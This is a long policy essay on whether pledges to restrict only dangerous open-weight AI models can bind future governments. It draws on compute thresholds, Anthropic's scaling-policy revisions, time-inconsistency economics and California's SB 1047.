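# Can safety advocates promise that only dangerous open AI models will be restricted?

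## The promise to restrict only dangerous open models

An AI language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Whoever has the file can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. These open-weight models include the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and those from its rival DeepSeek. Other developers keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell access through their own service. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's leading GPT models are closed.

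The difference matters for safety because the company behind a closed model can still watch for misuse, ban users, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model after release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on, and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. The paper also describes benefits of open weights. A hospital or bank can host an open-weight model without sending data back to a supplier, no supplier can change or discontinue it, and some safety research is impossible without access to the weights.

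Restricting only dangerous models requires a way to distinguish them from the rest. A compute threshold sorts models by the number of calculations used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators can check that number fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A capability threshold sorts models by their abilities, such as whether they give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. That is closer to the harm people worry about, but somebody has to design the test and decide which results count as dangerous.

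### Amodei's version, and the letter he was answering

Safety advocates are the people and organisations, including some AI companies, who argue for rules to guard against catastrophic AI risks. Many of them promise that developers will remain free to release models openly unless the models exceed a danger threshold.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the clearest current version of this promise in a company post of 27 July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little against attackers, who are rarely legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (an alignment risk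 is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He praised industry proposals that would exempt weaker models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a more capable one.

This promise depends on what "sufficiently capable" means, and Amodei does not say who defines the term, who may redefine it, or what should happen to an open model that fails its test. Anthropic's policy proposals from the month before are more specific. They would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Governments could block releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe,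 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But Anthropic expected these criteria to change. It wrote that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so a capability threshold may later make sense, and that the list of covered risks may need adjusting.

That is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but it means Anthropic is vouching for a limit that it expects other people to change. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today may not be the best one to carry out later. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed that the plan depends on threshold definitions that do not yet exist and leaves much of the work of building the regime to policymakers.

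Amodei was replying to a campaign by a group of companies that, three days earlier, had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, at a time when the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signers at the start, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

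The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They would presumably accept a restriction that is not premature, though they do not explain how anyone would recognise one. They disagree with Amodei mainly about the burden of proof. He wants the evidence before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and he doubts that wide access always favours the defender. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Waiting for demonstrated harm may mean that the proof arrives after the copies have spread, but testing first gives somebody the power to set the pass mark.

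Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest firms in the name of safety. That commercial interest does not show that Amodei is insincere, but it gives developers of open models some reason to ask for more than his word.

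### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert (2026) expected the opposite in *6 months to live for open models*, published on 12 July, two weeks before Amodei's post. Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, which later signed the industry letter. He expected the US government to gain a "right to review" models above some capability level. He wrote that this level would shift "far slower" for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their makers lobby far more effectively.

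Restrictions can reach ordinary open models without any official lowering the threshold or breaking a promise. Suppose officials begin by reviewing every model more capable than this year's best. Closed models pass, officials get used to them, and the threshold for review gradually rises, but for open models it stays roughly where it was. Within a few years, ordinary open models exceed it, and developers who were told that only dangerous models would be restricted find that "dangerous" now includes models no more capable than the previous year's closed products.

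Lambert worried about a ban or an indefinite delay for any open-weight model meaningfully above the range of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He thought this was the most likely action and expected it within six months, by about 12 January 2027. He acknowledged that his information on White House discussions was unofficial.

By 3 December 2026 it had not happened. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the review framework the White House showed to companies in August left out open models. A day later, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering including them. In mid-November officials had still "stopped short of restricting" Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They were discussing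 a milder rule that would require American firms to disclose which Chinese models they use.

Open models did come under pressure, but by another route. A Commerce Department rule in effect since 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quoted unnamed insiders who said that the rule could push Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, into 2027, and that better defences against distillation had already delayed it. Moonshot's Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of that year. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported much the same on 3 December. So far, Lambert has been wrong about the form the pressure would take. But Amodei asked for both chip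 limits and action against distillation in the same post that disclaimed any ban. His promise covers only restrictions on releasing a model, so it doesn't rule out measures that keep the next open model from being trained.

### Earlier advocates drew the line lower

Amodei can speak only for Anthropic, and other safety advocates have wanted much stricter limits. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, sent draft rules to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. The rules would have applied to any system that was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP (roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, a 2020 model), had 80 billion parameters, or scored above 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Critics interpreted the requirements as an effective ban on open release. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 and developers later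 adapted thousands of times, exceeded the compute threshold. The Center nevertheless described its plan as affecting only a small fraction of AI development. It also planned to update the compute threshold as training methods became more efficient, which in practice would mean lowering it.

The Future Society, a think tank, proposed a category that began at the same 10²³ FLOP, or at 68 per cent on MMLU. Developers in that category would have had to be able to retract models already in use, which no publisher of open weights can do. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the research group Palisade Research, called for government action to stop the release of Llama 2. PauseAI, a campaign group, suggested official approval for training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters.

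These proposals are in the past, and some were short-lived. Ladish's demand lapsed when Meta released Llama 2. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, first proposed rules that would have put Llama 2 under a new agency. It then retreated to a ban on open release of models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or scoring above 85 per cent on MMLU. Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, would still have exceeded the compute threshold. In 2024, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the previous year's figure of 10²³. None of the older thresholds became law as a limit on open release.

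Advocates learned from criticism and raised their proposed threshold, which suggests good faith. But in 2023 they were just as sure that their proposals covered only a few dangerous models, and by 2024 the models in question were in everyday use. If a legislature had believed them, it would have written the lower threshold into law, and developers would have had to wait for its repeal.

### How close open models are to the line

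This promise is easy to make while no open model is near the threshold, but open models are now approaching it, at least for cyberattacks. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI based the estimate on two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also ran the models through simulated company networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The networks have no active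 defenders, and AISI treats these results as the weaker evidence. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It also warns that the figures do not show whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, independently placed GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

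Later results are mixed. The Decoder reported that the British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software, but far behind the leading American models. In August, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, which beat the top American models on one cyber benchmark and came just behind them on another, according to the company's own figures as relayed in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks of evaluation with selected security partners and then published them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

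In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report with the House select committee on China. It said an unnamed American developer had found in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months before that finding, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a competitor and was reported by legislators who want action against Chinese models. If it is correct, an open model has already reached a level that a leading safety advocate treated as dangerous in its own product, and it did so before the United States had any rule for how to respond.

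None of the people who could later change which models are restricted has made the promise. An agency could make such a change by rule, much as the Commerce Department did for overseas computing in November. Congress could do it by statute, and control of Congress is about to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a leading federal AI bill, possibly without her Republican co-author. A president could issue a new order or revise the review framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October. At that time, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. A court could strike down a threshold or read a phrase like "sufficiently capable" more broadly than its drafters intended.

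## Why a sincere promise can fail to bind

Governments sometimes break promises that they fully meant to keep. The standard explanation comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which found that a government that always picks the policy that looks best at the time often does worse than one that ties itself to a rule. This holds even if the government can predict the effects of its policies and everyone agrees on its goals, because people plan around what they expect it to do later. The work helped Kydland and Prescott win the 2004 Nobel Prize, and the background paper for the award describes the same problem in tax and monetary policy.

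### Houses on a flood plain

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses stand, protecting them is better than letting them flood. The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Living on the plain is worth 5 to the residents, dams and levees cost taxpayers 8, and floods would do 20 in damage to unprotected houses. If nobody builds, society's net benefit is 0. If people build and the government protects them, it is 5 − 8 = −3. If people build and the government does nothing, it is 5 − 20 = −15.

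The government announces that it will never pay for levees. A family that believed this would stay away, since building a house would gain it 5 and lose it 20. But the family can work out that once the houses are up, the government will be at −3 if it pays for levees and −15 if it doesn't, so it will pay. Since taxpayers will cover the levees, the family can expect to keep its 5. Families build, the army engineers follow with the levees, and society ends up 3 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. The government meant what it announced, and neither its aims nor its information changed, but refusing to pay stopped being the best policy as soon as the houses existed. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the problem.

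The mathematics is short. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂ in two periods, private people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled. A government that chooses the whole plan at the start has to include one more term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The term before the multiplication sign is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, and the second bracket is the effect of those decisions on society. The two ways of choosing give the same answer only if either is zero, meaning that people ignore future policy or that their early decisions make no difference. Otherwise the answers differ because nothing makes the later government weigh decisions that people have already made. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the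 later government may weigh the whole future correctly.

Kydland and Prescott's patent example is closer to open models. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly because it wants inventions, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. A promise of openness similarly encourages a company to train models for open release and a hospital to build its systems around them. After they have spent the money, an official who restricts the next release gains whatever safety the restriction brings and can no longer discourage that spending, though the official may still worry about future investment. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously propose refusing patent protection once the inventors have done their work. People argue about how long a patent should last, which means they are comparing rules.

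### New majorities and reinterpreting agencies

Kydland and Prescott assume a single agreed goal that stays fixed, so time inconsistency in the strict sense means that an actor departs from its own plan even though its aims haven't changed. A safety advocate could do that, but the advocates who promise openness hold none of the offices that would set the threshold for restricting models. Their promise is therefore more likely to fail because someone else changes the policy.

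In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described what he called coalitional drift: one majority makes a deal, voters replace it, and the new majority wants something different. Nobody has to change their mind or act in bad faith. Terry Moe, another political scientist, described how this prospect, which he called political uncertainty, affects the people who write the law. They know that their opponents may soon run the agency they are creating, so they load it with detailed rules and procedures that will hamper whoever comes next, even if the agency works less well. Private companies look ahead too. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration alters expectations at once, before the new government has done anything. A developer deciding today whether to train an open model therefore has to consider the next Congress as well as this one.

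Bureaucratic drift can happen without an election. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast studied this kind of drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what the lawmakers who empowered it intended. In the United States, reversing the agency by statute normally takes the agreement of both chambers and the president, so if any one of them prefers the agency's version, that version will probably stand. Suppose Congress restricts open models that give "serious help" with a biological weapon, and the agency decides that a high score on a test of graduate biology counts as serious help. The restriction would then cover many more models without any change to the statute's wording. Amodei's phrase "sufficiently capable" leaves room for the same kind of drift.

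Shepsle pointed out that the remedies for these two problems can work against each other. Lawmakers can keep an agency close to the original deal by supervising it constantly, but a new majority inherits that supervision and can use it to push the agency somewhere else. Making the agency independent protects it from later majorities but gives it more freedom to drift by itself. An advocate's sincerity solves neither problem, and an advocate who wants a stable threshold has to decide which is the bigger danger.

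### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, whose chief executive made the promise about open models, has changed a major promise about its own conduct. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which based the safeguards a model needed on its capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

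The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

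Anthropic (2026) also said that the capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had meanwhile moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve. The company cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

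Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a further reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant pausing for years. He thought this put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because staff would constantly need to argue that models were below the threshold or safeguards were good enough.

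Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. The chief executive and one other officer can propose changes to any of these promises, and the board approves the changes after consulting a separate trust.

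Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". One commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another complained that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Another objection was that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions and had seen few specifics about who had relied on which commitments. He also wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

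In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for Anthropic to openly drop its pledge to pause than to keep one it would not follow. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

This looks partly like time inconsistency in the strict sense. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing its own staff to build better safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. By 2026 it already had those benefits, and most of the burden of keeping the pledge lay ahead. But the company says it also learned that its original plan was flawed, whereas the government in the flood-plain example learned nothing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has honestly learned something or has simply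 found its promise burdensome, because it would publish much the same explanation in either case.

The change loosened a limit on Anthropic itself, so it is not evidence that the company would tighten limits on open models. But the pledge was sincere and prominent, and Anthropic, which had the power to change it, did so after 29 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the new version less than six weeks later.

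### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to compare the effect of perfect sincerity among the advocates with the effect of a commitment device, which is any arrangement that makes a promise harder to break or penalizes breaking it.

Suppose that each year there is a 30 per cent chance that the people in office intend to keep the promise, regardless of who held office the year before. If they do, there is a 2 per cent chance that they lower or reinterpret the threshold that year so that it covers more open models. If they don't, the chance is 20 per cent. The overall risk is therefore 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6 per cent a year. The threshold has an 85.4 per cent chance of lasting one year, and its chance of lasting five years is 0.854⁵, or about 45 per cent.

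A developer can pay 10 now to build a business on open models. It will receive 20 if the threshold survives for five years and nothing if it doesn't, so it needs a survival chance of at least 50 per cent to break even.

| | Revision risk per year | Chance of surviving five years | Expected return on paying 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14.6% | 45% | 9.1 |
| Promise-keepers become perfectly sincere (2% falls to 0) | 14.0% | 47% | 9.4 |
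| A device halves the others' risk (20% falls to 10%) | 7.6% | 67% | 13.5 |

Making the promise-keepers perfectly sincere adds less than two percentage points, and the developer still doesn't invest. They were already reliable and they govern less than a third of the time, so making them more reliable can't achieve much. The device adds about 22 points, which is enough to make the investment worthwhile.

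The developer's decision is sensitive to the assumptions. If whoever won office at the start kept it for all five years, the threshold would have just over a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and the developer would barely break even without any device. Perfect sincerity would raise that chance to 53 per cent, and the device would raise it to 68 per cent, an increase about six times as large. With the original yearly draws, the chance would also be just over 50 per cent if promise-keepers held office 40 per cent of the time instead of 30. A developer therefore has reason to follow the polls, but not to put more trust in a promise.

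### What an agreement in advance can achieve

Everyone could try to solve this by agreeing on a threshold now and binding themselves to it. But Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016), in *Collective Commitment*, found a limit on what such agreements can achieve, even if making them takes no resources and nobody can break them.

Their model starts with a legislature considering a moderate reform that may later lead to a radical one, and its payoffs also work for open models. Here the moderate reform is a narrow rule that restricts only dangerous models, and the radical one is a broad rule that also covers ordinary open models. If the narrow rule passes, extending it into the broad one turns out to be feasible with probability q. The legislature has three groups of equal size. The cautious group gains 1 from the narrow rule and loses 2 from the broad one. The hawks gain 1 from the broad rule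 and lose 2 from the narrow one, perhaps because they think it gives false reassurance. The pragmatists gain from either but prefer the broad rule.

Once the narrow rule is in place and expansion is feasible, the pragmatists and hawks have the votes to expand it, and everyone knows this in advance. The cautious group expects (1 − q) − 2q, or 1 − 3q, from passing the narrow rule, so it votes yes only if q is below one third. The hawks expect q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2, so they vote yes only if q is above two thirds. If q is between one third and two thirds, both groups vote no and no rule passes, although a majority would have preferred a narrow rule that stayed narrow.

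Now suppose the legislature can bind itself. The cautious group offers the pragmatists a narrow rule that nobody can ever expand, and both groups prefer it to no rule. This is essentially the safety advocates' promise with a guarantee. But the hawks can offer the pragmatists a binding plan to expand the rule if that proves feasible, and both groups prefer that plan to the narrow rule. The cautious group and the hawks, however, would both rather have no rule than the hawks' plan. This brings them back to no rule, so every option loses to another.

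Roessler and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Either no binding plan beats the outcome that later votes would produce without a commitment, or the plans that beat it belong to a circle like the one above. If one plan defeats all the others, it leads to the same results as having no commitment. So any agreement the legislators can settle on gives them only what they would have had anyway.

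The result depends on a condition the economists call power consistency. Any coalition that could win a decision when it comes up must also be able to win it in advance, when people compare two plans that differ only in that decision. If the condition fails, a commitment makes a clear improvement in some cases.

A sincere promise about open models mostly fails to bind because the officials who might reinterpret a threshold in 2029 and the majority that might amend it in 2031 have no say in a deal made in 2026. Roessler and colleagues call changes of government "a similar source of time inconsistency", which is a looser use of the term than Kydland and Prescott's. They write that a government that can bind its successors will usually want to, and that doing so may increase overall efficiency. Their theorem therefore does not show that a binding threshold would be useless.

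A binding threshold would be valuable because the deal leaves out people who will later hold power and have a reason to undo it. Roessler and colleagues expect later generations to try, and doubt that suitable commitment devices will usually be available. An ordinary statute is a weak commitment device, since one legislature generally cannot bind the next. The condition fits better over a short period, such as a single Congress, when roughly the same members would write the threshold and vote on any amendment under the same rules. A pledge among them to leave the threshold alone would add little to what they were going to do anyway.

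One way out of the circle is to rule out plans that single out particular groups. Roessler and colleagues show, in an example about a trade reform with winners and losers, that a long-term reform beats the remaining options once discriminatory plans are excluded. A comparable principle for AI would treat open and closed models alike at the same level of capability, which would answer Lambert's worry that the threshold will rise only for closed models. However, the economists apply the principle to parties whose positions are interchangeable. Open and closed developers differ because only a closed developer can withdraw a model after release, and legislators could reasonably say that this justifies a different threshold.

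### When the threshold ought to move

Sometimes, though, lowering the threshold would be right. Whoever sets a threshold in 2026 is guessing which abilities will turn out to be dangerous. If researchers find in 2028 that models below it can help someone start an epidemic, a rule that nobody can change would leave those models unrestricted. Officials who lowered the threshold in response would be keeping the promise to restrict only dangerous models, but a developer who had invested in a model just below the old threshold would still lose the money.

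The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time, even if nobody amends it. A compute threshold, for example, lets through increasingly dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, call this kind of change drift. It doesn't depend on a disloyal agency or a new majority, and they argue that it can be a good reason to give an agency discretion.

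In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the outcome of a policy is the policy itself plus the state of the world. The state is zero in the first period, then moves up or down by γ with equal probability. A legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what that legislator wanted. Suppose legislators fix a policy that is ideal in the first period and cannot agree on an update. In the second period the outcome misses by γ, and they lose γ². An agency that sees the change can correct for it, but will aim at its own preferred outcome. If that is a distance d from what a legislator wants, the legislator loses d². Delegating is therefore better in that period whenever d is smaller than γ, meaning that the agency and the legislator differ by less than the state has changed. Callander and Krehbiel find that legislators can agree to delegate because passing a new statute takes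 a supermajority, which makes it hard for them to respond to events themselves.

γ is likely to be large in AI, which favours discretion. But Callander and Krehbiel consider the welfare of legislators and leave out developers who must invest before they know what the agency will do. Their analysis therefore omits the problem Kydland and Prescott identified. An agency that responds well to new evidence may still deter investors who can't predict its response.

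Economists call this the choice between rules and discretion, but a rule does not have to be rigid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that prescribes the same action in all circumstances, such as never giving flood relief, from one that sets out beforehand different responses to different circumstances. "Restrict open models only when they are dangerous" could be a rule of the second kind, but only if it specified in advance what evidence counts as danger. If it leaves that to whichever officials are in office, it gives them discretion, and a developer knows little more than before about which models will be restricted.

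An escape clause is a compromise that keeps a commitment in force but names when its holder may set it aside. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recommended one when it helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. In the version that Karnofsky quotes, a company could carry on despite inadequate safeguards if less careful competitors were rushing ahead. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Having to admit this would discourage a company from using the clause for convenience.

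Anthropic's own clause became easier to use over time. As Williams and Freund recount, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose reckless progress was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0 the company no longer needs an exception, because the stricter safeguards are mainly recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky defends the new flexibility by arguing that a rigid commitment can force a company into sacrifices that help nobody. He would make one only if he could state in advance a condition that would hold up well, and he doubts that anyone can do so for a unilateral pause.

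For open models, an escape clause might let officials lower the threshold only after they publish a specified kind of evidence. Judging by the invented numbers, developers could accept this, since the developer in the example can tolerate a revision risk of nearly 13 per cent a year. Suppose that real evidence of danger appears in 5 per cent of years, whoever is in office, and that the clause prevents every other revision. The threshold would then have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years, higher than with the device in the table, and officials could still act on the evidence.

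It is hard to write down in advance what the evidence would be. Anthropic could not settle whether its models had crossed its own biological threshold, even with full access to them and a laboratory trial. A government would be judging other people's models, often in a hurry. If its results were as ambiguous as Anthropic's, whoever was in office would have to decide whether the clause applied.

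## California's frontier model bills, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill that came close to turning the promise into law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, SB 1047, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model, open or closed, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The prohibition covered only the largest models and copies derived from them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and a year later he signed a milder one by Wiener, SB 53. The two bills differed on who could later change the threshold that determined which models were covered.

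### What the agency could change

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

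By 2027, and every year after that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the two compute figures, but it could not have changed the dollar figures.

| Part of the definition | Figure in the bill | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | The agency, with a board's approval |
| Cost of that computing | More than $100 million | Only the Legislature, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment |
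| Computing used in fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The agency, with a board's approval |
| Cost of that computing | More than $10 million | Only the Legislature, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment |

Because a model had to exceed both figures, the cost floor limited what the agency could do with the compute threshold. Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. Training with 10²⁶ operations then costs $100 million, so the agency could cut the compute threshold even to zero without covering any more models. If computing became half as expensive, a model would need more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered. Lowering the compute threshold would bring in new models only if computing were more expensive than in this example, and each of those would still have cost over $100 million. As thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* puts it, the compute threshold could exempt a model that was otherwise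 covered, "but not the reverse".

The agency had more room to expand coverage of fine-tuning. At the same price, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million, so by lowering the compute threshold it could have covered projects that cost between $10 million and $30 million.

The first versions of the bill had no cost floor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis from spring 2024, describes a definition that included models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations if developers could expect them to be about as capable as a model trained with that many in 2024. Wiener then announced the $100 million floor, stressing that he was concerned only with the "absolute largest models", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi argues that the change severely weakened the bill. The old wording was closer to a capability threshold. The new wording gave small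 developers more certainty but exempted dangerous models that cost less than the floor to train, which the old wording would have covered.

Amendments in June 2024 gave the agency the power to change the compute figures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The most advanced models of the time had been trained with about 10²⁵ operations, and the committee thought a model of that size might one day be able to cause critical harm. It also thought models trained with 10²⁶ operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case the threshold should rise. It called the agency's discretion "considerably constrained" because any update had to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed "the greatest risk".

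These constraints were fairly loose. The committee noted that the European Union already used a comparable threshold of 10²⁵, which the European Commission can amend. An agency that had to consider international standards could therefore have justified a large reduction. By the time the bill passed in August, its drafters had also replaced "the greatest risk" with "significant risk", which could describe many more models.

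The committee told critics that the cost floor "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". Later in the same analysis, it wrote that the Legislature might need to alter the floor if training with 10²⁶ operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous. Lowering it on that evidence would have been consistent with the promise to restrict only dangerous models. But the floor protected developers only from the agency, and legislators were already discussing when they might lower it.

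### What the amendments did for open models

Open-source critics objected to the agency's power and to the duties the bill placed on anyone who published a large model. In July, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* criticized a "politically-controlled agency with unilateral power to set standards". It also argued that developers would struggle to offer large open models in California because the bill required them to stop other people from making harmful modifications.

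The sponsors responded in August with amendments, which Calvin described for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments abolished a planned Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the compute figures to the existing Government Operations Agency. They enlarged the board that would approve the agency's decisions from five members to nine. They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Without that floor, the agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold without limit, and a small team adapting a large open model might have taken on the duties of a major developer.

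Calvin called the new floor "permanent" and correctly wrote that no government agency could change it. This limit on agencies was an improvement for people who modify open models, but the Legislature could have amended the floor like any other part of the statute.

The amendments did less to limit political control. The final bill reserved a board seat for someone from the open-source community and limited members to eight consecutive years. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and whoever appointed a member could have removed them at will. The agency that would have proposed the compute threshold is also part of the governor's administration. The board might have restrained an agency acting on its own, but a new governor who wanted a different threshold could have replaced most of the board and directed the agency to propose one.

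The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener answered the complaint about modifications by citing the fine-tuning floor and amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". A company would not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines, but before releasing a model it would still have had to test what modified copies might do and take reasonable care to prevent them from causing critical harm.

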